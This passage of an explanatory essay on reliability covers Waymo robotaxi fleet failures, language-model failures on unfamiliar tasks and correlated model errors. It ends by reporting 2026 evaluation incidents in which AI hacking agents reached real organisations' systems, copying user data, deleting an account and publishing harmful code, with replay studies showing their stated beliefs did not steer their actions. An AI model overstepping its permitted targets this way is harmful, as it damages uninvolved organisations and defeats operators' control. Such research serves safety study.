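Lost phone signals may also have contributed. The blackout disrupted mobile networks, and CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with Waymo's staff. Waymo said that replies were late, which implies that at least some requests got through. Both explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies, because adding agents does not help a car that cannot reach them. Either way, the power cut that darkened the traffic lights also disabled much of the fallback for dark lights. This was a common-mode failure, like the loss of both guidance units on Ariane 5.

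Stopping was a poor fallback for the same reason that shutting down was a poor one on the rocket. One stationary car is a nuisance, but dozens can block the streets of a whole district. According to Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a car arguably does not meet the standard for Level 4 if it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not. He would class it as Level 3, which relies on a person to take over when alerted.

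### How one cause overwhelms the staff

An example with invented numbers shows how ample spare capacity can disappear. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and 40 agents who each take one minute to answer a question, so together they can answer 40 questions a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a question about once every 100 minutes, for a reason unrelated to the other cars, such as a badly parked van. The agents then receive about 10 questions a minute and are idle three quarters of the time. More than 40 questions would arrive in the same minute by chance less than once in a million years.

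If the power fails and each car meets enough dark signals to send a request every 20 minutes, the agents receive 50 requests a minute but answer only 40, so the queue grows by 10 a minute. If requests kept arriving at that rate, the wait would grow without limit. A car that sent a request after one hour would wait 15 minutes, and one that sent a request after four hours would wait an hour.

In a real fleet, the queue eventually stops growing because a car sends no new questions while it waits. In the example, the queue levels off when 200 cars are stopped, since the other 800 send only 40 questions a minute. The last column of the table shows what happens if the agents also need two minutes per answer because the scenes are confusing.

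| | Ordinary day | Blackout | Blackout with slower answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each car asks once every | 100 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Answers possible per minute | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Cars standing still at any time | about 10 | about 200 | about 600 |
| Time from question to answer | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |

With 500 cars, the same blackout would bring only 25 questions a minute, which the 40 agents could easily handle. A company could get through several blackouts safely while its fleet grew, then fail in the next one without having changed any software. Similarly, the overflow in binary search stayed hidden until arrays grew large enough to trigger it.

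Waymo told the city in March 2026 that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for its whole fleet. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, so there were about 36 cars per agent. That may be more than enough agents on an ordinary day.

The real jams were probably worse than in the example, because some robotaxis were blocking others. A car that has its answer still cannot move if the car in front is waiting for one. Smith pointed out that clearing such a jam may require answering certain cars first, which is difficult if the software treats each car as independent. He had also seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and thought these could make delays grow faster than the shortage of agents alone would.

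The queue in the example clears within minutes once the lights come back on, so it is not a metastable failure like the one at Amazon's lease managers. Halving the number of requests from the cars during the blackout would also clear it, in about ten minutes. Waymo's main remedy was to have the cars send fewer requests. It began giving them information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively".

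Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the regulator, wanted the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, said that less human interference would be safer. He said that the cars could have pulled over without a phone connection, and that regulators had required one. Waymo's remedy is closer to Riggs's view, and it deals directly with the overload. But the checks existed to catch mistakes, and Waymo did not say how often an agent's answer had changed what a car did, so it is hard to judge how much safety the company gave up by requesting fewer checks.

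### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* described a more general form of the problem. Designers leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. These tasks come up rarely, so people get little practice at them and may have to act before they clearly understand the situation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training their operators.

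This fits remote assistance well, because an agent receives a question about a street in another city from a car the agent was not watching a moment earlier, while other cars wait.

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, where a few operators look after one process. Robotaxi fleets add a difficulty because each agent looks after many cars. As the software improves, the cars send fewer routine questions, and the company can reasonably employ fewer agents per car. A growing share of the remaining questions will probably come from unusual events, some of which affect hundreds of cars at once. If better software halves the ordinary questions in the example and the company cuts its agents from 40 to 20, ordinary days go as smoothly as before, but the blackout stops 600 cars instead of 200.

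### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reported that this was in San Antonio, Texas, and that the flood swept the car away. Nobody was hurt.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. It owns them all and can change their software or instructions remotely, so such a recall doesn't require taking them to a garage. The defect, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed, is that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects floodwater. The sensors detected the water, but the car responded wrongly. Slowing is right for a shallow puddle, and stopping suddenly on a fast road can also be dangerous, which may be why the software kept the car moving.

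The interim remedy, which Waymo applied the same day, narrowed the cars' operational design domain rather than improving how they handle floods. Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. The final remedy was still under development on 11 May, when NHTSA acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Narrowing the domain was quick and sensible, but it works only where somebody can foresee the flood, and a car that meets unexpected water on a fast road still needs to stop.

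Waymo's robotaxis drove into freeway construction zones several times that spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into pre-planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. They either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

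The dates matter as much as the totals, because when seven cars with the same software misread a closure in one day, the next car to arrive may well do the same. Human drivers also misread closures, but usually one at a time and for different reasons.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote agents to help a car that has entered a construction zone. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the cars off the state's freeways after what Waymo called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

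### School buses and the limits of a patch

In every US state, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and along its other side, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and judged that there had probably been other such incidents, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

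Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour to a bad interaction between a rule against holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses, and a new method of predicting what other road users would do, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After the change, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the rule then made the car move on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the rule was already in the software before the change and had not caused this behaviour. The rule had depended on the old predictions, much as the old code in the Patriot depended on both clock readings being wrong in the same way.

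The repair gives waiting for the bus priority over getting out of the way. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November and announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, as saying the updates had raised performance "to a level better than human drivers".

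Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, was not convinced that Waymo's software updates had worked. In a letter that the regulator published, the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had written on 5 November that the updates were in place. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the new software. But by 5 December the district knew of a 20th violation, and a spokesman said the citation had come after Waymo reported the problem fixed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*.

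On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus despite the November repair. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which was picking up children. It then sent a query to a remote agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The repair gave waiting for the bus priority over moving on, but that could not help once the agent had wrongly answered that there was no school bus with active signals. The agent had time to answer, so having more agents would not necessarily have prevented this failure.

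The regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. It is examining whether the repair was adequate, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

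Neither fact shows how well the repair worked. Most incidents came after the repair, but possibly only because that period was much longer. For example, if violations fell by two thirds, from 1.5 a week to 0.5, there would be about 14 in the nine weeks before the repair was complete and 18 in 36 school weeks afterwards. The incidents therefore show that the problem continued, but not that the repair did nothing. Waymo's months without a citation include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation also requires a camera or a witness.

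To test a patch, engineers can replay the situations in which the software failed and check that it now works. Passing is good evidence that they have removed that cause, but little evidence about other causes of the same mistake, such as a wrong answer from an agent. To assess those, they need to know how many stopped school buses the cars have met since the repair. If a car behaves correctly in 300 independent encounters, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of trials. At 100 encounters a day, that would mean about one violation a day. The encounters also have to resemble future ones. Waymo's fix for closed ramps in Phoenix did not prepare its cars for the cones in the Bay Area.

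Human drivers committed the vast majority of the thousands of stop-arm violations that Austin recorded that school year, according to School Bus Fleet. But humans drive far more cars there than Waymo does, so a fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus for each.

### What a good crash record can and cannot show

Waymo's overall safety record is a strong argument in its favour. The company says that, in the cities where it operates, its cars have 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and 92 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that independent analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that its cars are safer than human drivers.

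The comparison is between crashes per mile driven without a human at the wheel and an estimated rate for human drivers. An early study of this kind covered 7.14 million miles. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, regard it as better evidence than public crash reports, which do not include the miles driven. But they warn that the quality of the comparison depends on how closely the two groups match in location, type of road and driving conditions. If Waymo keeps its cars off roads that may flood, for example, the human figure should leave out crashes on flooded roads.

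Lin and colleagues also note that Waymo has a stake in the result and holds the mileage data needed to check it. They do not think this invalidates the study, but they ask for open methods and independent replication. Waymo's advantage is too large for a moderate error in the human figure to reverse. If the study's estimate of the human rate of serious-injury crashes were double the true rate, Waymo's reduction in those crashes would still be 82 percent.

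Rarer outcomes are harder to measure. Fatal crashes in the United States happen roughly once per 100 million miles driven. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would therefore have about a 37 percent chance of completing 100 million miles without one. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its fatal crash rate was lower than the average driver's.

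Fleet-wide events are harder still, partly because they are not counted in a crash rate. A car that stops in an intersection during a blackout drives no miles and may hit nothing. In March 2026, a stationary Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and the ambulance had to back out and take another route. That would not count as a crash either.

An average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures happen separately or together, as they did in the imagined storm that drove every ant colony into a mill. Suppose each of 1,000 cars blocks a road for an hour once in 1,000 days. If the failures are independent, the city has about one blocked road a day, which the police can deal with. If all the cars fail together, the city has 1,000 blocked roads at once, perhaps just after an earthquake, but it also has a 61 percent chance of seeing no failures in the first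 500 days. The sample size for such events is the number of blackouts or earthquakes the fleet has been through, and millions of ordinary miles add almost nothing to it.

Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. He and Cummings also want companies to be required to get further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. In July 2026 San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, after Waymo cars were part of the gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). A drill in which several hundred cars request help at once, with the phone network switched off for some of them, would test the fallback directly, before the next disaster.

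## Language models on tasks unlike their training

Nobody can list the conditions a large language model is suited to in the way that Waymo can list the streets, weather and speeds for which it approves its cars. Developers train these neural networks to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. The companies behind the leading models rarely publish the training data, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a task is new to a model. A model also accepts any text as input, and its answer to an unfamiliar task normally looks just like its other answers.

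Researchers have to find out by experiment which tasks a model can handle, but people can describe an unlimited number of tasks, and researchers can test only some of them.

### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that a system trained to predict the next word would do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

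Shifting each letter of "planned" forward 12 places in the alphabet gives "bxmzzqp". Moving each letter back 12 places decodes it, so b becomes p. The method is the same for every shift, but a shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12, partly because people use it to hide spoilers. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded once with each shift. It decoded the shift-13 version perfectly, but for the shift-12 version it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

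This failure is silent because the wrong answer is fluent, has the right number of words and starts with the right letter. A reader who doesn't check it against the cipher has no reason to doubt it.

Accuracy also depended on the wording of the answer when the shift stayed at 13. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13 percent when it was an unlikely string of words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" This is a covariate shift, since the cipher stayed the same.

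McCoy and colleagues explained the effect with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the letters, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. If the model read the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, and the second would make no difference. Suppose its imperfect reading favours the right word over a wrong one by 5 to 1, but the wrong word is 20 times as common. The odds are then 4 to 1 in favour of the wrong word. If the right word is the one that is 20 times as common, the odds are 100 to 1 in its favour. The formula describes the problem the model has to solve, but the model may not calculate anything like it internally.

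McCoy and colleagues claimed only that unlikely cases are harder for language models, not impossible. They used the simplest prompts and noted that telling a model to work step by step can raise accuracy a lot.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in preview in September 2024, to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely, but that the gap between common and rare tasks had almost closed. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 percent.

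Some of that gap returned on harder versions of the tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. It also wrote longer chains of reasoning when the answer was unlikely. Training for reasoning had greatly widened the range of problems the model could handle, but its results still depended on how common the answer was.

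### Small models with known training data

McCoy and colleagues had to estimate what was common in the training data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Chengshuai Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this by training their own models from scratch on artificial exercises. The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

Each exercise applies operations to a short string of letters. The two operations are rotation, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and shift, which moves the first letter to the end. Rotating LAMP gives YNZC, and shifting that gives NZCY. The model has to write both the intermediate string and the final one.

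The models got every exercise completely right on combinations they had been trained on. Zhao and colleagues then trained a model on every pair of operations except two rotations in a row. On that pair, it always wrote the intermediate string correctly but got the final string right only 0.01 percent of the time. Two rotations of 13 places restore the original string, so the answer for LAMP is LAMP. The model tended to continue as it would for the most similar pair in its training, which would give NZCY.

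Another test used two operations, rotating a string and shifting it, that give the same result in either order. A model trained on only one order was asked to use the other. It got every final string right and every intermediate string wrong, because it was still using the order it had learned. Anyone who checked only the final answers would have concluded that the model could follow both orders.

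A model trained only on rotations scored 0 percent on shifts, but no learner could have done better, since nothing in its training showed what a shift was. The failure to combine two familiar operations is more informative, because the model had been trained on each of them.

Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and often added or dropped letters to get back to four. Models trained only on exercises with one number of steps could not do exercises with a different number. Zhao and colleagues found that stray symbols in a question reduced accuracy, especially when placed among the letters or the names of the operations.

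These gaps were easy to close. A model quickly learned the new combination during further training in which about 15 of every 100,000 examples were of the new kind. Developers can therefore close a gap once they know about it, and a published report of a failure may soon be out of date.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that apparently structured reasoning can be a mirage that comes from patterns in the training data. Their evidence supports this well for their small models, but less well for commercial ones. Training a network on only two operations is unlikely to teach it a general way of combining operations, but commercial models are trained on a huge variety. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned two larger models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same kind of exercise. That makes their view more plausible, although the exercises were artificial.

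They also proved an upper limit on a model's expected error in use. Like the earlier limit for spam filters, it grows with the distance between the training data and the new tasks. For commercial models, the data needed to measure that distance are secret.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested commercial reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopover and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

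Shojaee and colleagues tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, running each puzzle 25 times at each size and checking every move with a simulator. On easy puzzles, models that answered directly did as well as or better than those that reasoned at length. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero for both kinds of model. Near that size, the reasoning models started to write less, although they were well below their output limit.

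The models failed at about the same problem sizes even when they were given the solution method and only had to carry out the steps.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiment. He acknowledged that Claude Opus, itself a language model, wrote most of this reply. His clearest point was that the models scored zero for not solving versions of the River Crossing puzzle that have no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be together, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

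Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. The limit was 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A move takes about 10 tokens, so the 4,095 moves for 12 disks need about 41,000 and the 8,191 moves for 13 disks need about 82,000. When he asked several models for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, they usually wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

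Shojaee and colleagues later removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the models' accuracy had collapsed well before either limit. Lawsen accepted this for Hanoi but suggested that the models stopped early to keep their answers from getting too long, and quoted output in which one model gave that reason. Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, because the models often made an illegal move long before the end. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255.

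A model's results can collapse suddenly even if its method has not broken down. A model that gets each move right with a probability of 99.9 percent would complete eight disks 77 percent of the time, ten disks 36 percent and 12 disks less than 2 percent. In these results, however, individual moves apparently became less reliable as the puzzle grew. At a constant error rate, a model that makes its first mistake after about 40 moves on average would complete the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at that size.

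Two further experiments removed the need for one long answer. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time and gave it the new position after each batch. It still began to fail at about eight disks. When two copies of the model worked on the puzzle together, they struggled with as few as four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without end. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) let a model make one move at a time and see the result, but this did not delay the collapse.

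The results for River Crossing were very different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, and Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That takes nearly 200 crossings, but it can be done by repeating the same two steps, in which two pairs row over and one pair rows back. The model had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

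The length of a solution is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will find it. Shojaee and colleagues also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. They suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so models may have seen few of them in training. This explanation fits McCoy and colleagues' results, but nobody outside the companies that train the models can check it.

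Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) report in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* that newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, also lost accuracy abruptly in tests on nine puzzles, often by more than 50 percent. They interpret an abrupt fall as a sign of brittle pattern matching, but they also give a formula that shows how a small, constant error rate produces one.

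Shojaee and colleagues wanted to test reasoning, so they did not let the models run programs. Someone who relies on the answers will care more about how models perform with tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models on unfamiliar problems that need many steps, with and without the ability to run code. Both collapsed on the longest problems without code, but their accuracy per step stayed much steadier when they could use it, because an ordinary program carried out the exact steps.

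### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that fails may give the same wrong answer every time or a different one on each attempt. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the error is of each kind by splitting it into bias² and variance, as in the flu forecasts but without the noise term. Here the variance is measured across many answers from the same model to the same question. The paper calls variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

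Suppose the right answer is 10, and a model answers 7 half the time and 11 the other half. Its average answer is 9, which is off by 1, so the squared bias is 1. Each answer is 2 away from that average, so the variance is 4. The mean squared error is the sum of the two, 5, and four fifths of it comes from the model's inconsistency.

One study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from inconsistency between attempts.

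Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain why longer attempts are more inconsistent. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were still more inconsistent, though about as accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since an attempt that has already gone wrong may run longer.

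Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and on easy questions a smaller share of their errors was inconsistent. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. The share can rise even as a model improves. If bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, total error drops from 8 to 3, while the inconsistent share (variance divided by total error) rises from one half to two thirds.

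Averaging several attempts reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. In the example with the answers 7 and 11, averaging eight attempts cuts the variance from 4 to 0.5 and the total error from 5 to 1.5. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern by averaging up to 32 attempts from o4-mini. Averaging works for questions, but a system that acts in the world often can't undo its first attempt and try again.

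Hägele and colleagues argue that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements are only indirect evidence for this. The method needs tasks with a known right answer, so it can't measure hidden or open-ended goals, and the models they tested date from summer 2025. They also say that consistent errors could dominate if developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal.

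### Unfamiliar games

The strongest evidence against a fixed limit comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The best AI model at release scored 0.50 percent.

By July, Claude Opus 5 had the best score, about 30 percent. On 3 September the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent. Scores had risen far above the March result within six months, so that result did not show a lasting limit on what language models can do.

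On the same day, the foundation also reported a score of 99.9 percent for the same model. The scores differed because they came from different harnesses, the programs that pass the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The standard harness works the same way for every company's model. The other used features OpenAI had designed for managing context, the text available to a model as it works. The foundation uses the 62.7 percent score to compare models.

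The 37-point gap shows that the range depends on both the model and its harness, just as the overflow in binary search depended on both the algorithm and the integer type. The 99.9 percent result applies to the combination that produced it, but it doesn't predict how the model will do in a harness without those features.

It is harder to judge how much the scores show about unfamiliar tasks. The games were new in March, but from then on developers knew what kind of test to expect and could have trained their models on similar games. Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that such training can work with only a few examples. The models can now do something they could not do before, but this may be because they became better at handling new situations, because training made these situations less new, or both.

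Language models still have trouble with long tasks. *Openhagen Worlds* (November 2026) tests models on simulated scientific problems, some of which take many linked stages. A strong recent model solved most of the short problems but only 8 of the 14 with eight stages, while a reference program solved 13. In a trial of three longer problems, with up to 20 stages, GPT-6.1 Sol solved at most two of eight examples of each. These results are preliminary because the longer problems were candidates for a future version of the test.

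### One model for millions of users

Millions of people use the same popular language model, so one weakness can cause a common-mode failure, in which many decisions go wrong together. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20 percent of the time. If they judge independently, all five reject the applicant once in 3,125 cases. If they all use the same model and get the same answer from it, all five reject the applicant once in five cases, even though each employer's error rate is still 20 percent.

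Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used economic theory in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* to prove that when several decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, their decisions can be worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In an invented example, two firms each hire one person from three candidates, two good and one weak. The firms choose in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or with a program that both firms can buy. The staff rank the weak candidate first 20 percent of the time, second 30 percent and last 50 percent. The program's figures are 10, 40 and 50 percent, so it makes the worst mistake half as often. The two firms' staff judge independently, but the program gives both firms the same ranking. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the weak candidate.

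| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 24% | 25.75% |
| Firm uses the program | 17% | 25% |

Each firm does better with the program whatever the other firm does, so both buy it. Each then hires the weak candidate 25 percent of the time, up from 24 percent when both relied on their staff. The firm that chooses second has lost the benefit of an independent opinion, even when nothing unusual happens. If the program ranks the weak candidate second, that firm will hire them.

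Using models from different companies does not fully solve the problem, because their errors overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had four options, so two models picking wrong answers at random would have agreed only a third of the time. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company or with the same architecture. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when from different companies.

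Some of this agreement may come from the test questions. Many models will choose a wrong option that seems plausible, and if the answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly will be marked wrong for the same answer. As models improve, such questions probably account for a larger share of their remaining errors. This could exaggerate the correlation, though plausible wrong answers are still real errors when models give them outside a test.

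Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that a model grading other models' answers gives higher scores to models that resemble it. If two models are each wrong on 10 percent of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 percent. If the second is wrong on half the questions that the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 5 percent, and a check by the second model misses up to five times as many errors as it would if the errors were independent.

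These findings are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues, who compared repeated attempts by one model. Asking the same model again tends to reveal inconsistent errors but not consistent ones. Consistent errors also affect every user of the model and are the ones a similar model is most likely to repeat.

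## AI agents that reached real computers during tests in 2026

An *AI agent* is a language model that runs commands on a computer, reads the results and chooses the next command, sometimes for a day or more. Its mistakes can therefore do harm without a person acting on its answers. In 2026, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. Unlike the models that went wrong on the Tower of Hanoi, these agents worked competently for hours, but on machines that had nothing to do with the test.

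### A test with an open connection

Before releasing a new model, AI companies often measure how well it can break into computers. A common method is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which testers build a fictional network, hide secret text (the flag) on one of its machines and tell the model to get it. This is safe as long as the test is sealed off, so that the model can reach only simulated targets.

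On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during exercises built by another company, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models in every prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

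In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

| Model | How it came to leave the exercise | What it wrote about its targets | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget of text |
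| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | Real, but part of the exercise | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It found a route to the internet early on | Part of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Part of a replica of the internet, and later real | It stopped the attack |

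Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so it could measure what the models could do, and it had relied on the test environment being sealed. The prompts also didn't limit where the models could look for the flag.

The real harm was moderate. Opus 4.7 copied a company's user data and deleted an account. Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, where 15 outside systems installed it within an hour, and then got into a security firm's database. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything.

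### What the models wrote and what they did

These models write out their reasoning as they work. In July, Anthropic accepted much of that reasoning as accurate and said the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. By then, its researchers had replayed parts of the records with small changes to see whether different evidence changed the models' actions.

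Mythos 5's record caused the most concern. Early on, the model wrote that publishing its software would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated and never seriously reconsidered. When fresh copies of the model were shown each piece of evidence from the run separately, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only 1 percent of its actions.

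The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. In 88 percent of these replays, up from about 11 percent, the model wrote that the target might be real, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time with or without the added signs. If its stated belief had been guiding its actions, it should have gone ahead less often. Only a flat statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by that route. A reminder to attack only the named targets stopped it in 90 percent of replays when given immediately before the action, but in only 40 percent when given three steps earlier.

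Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed, without checking that it had permission to use the company's site, that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. When given further evidence that the company was real, the model still used the site in 67 percent of replays, compared with 69 percent before. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 percent, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

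The research model stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but that may have been luck. In replays from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which assumption is more accurate.

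The same model behaved much better in replays where the instructions let it end an impossible task without penalty. It always ended the task within four steps of finding that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during its run, but a bug in Anthropic's test program kept the command from working.

### Lost skill and misdirected skill

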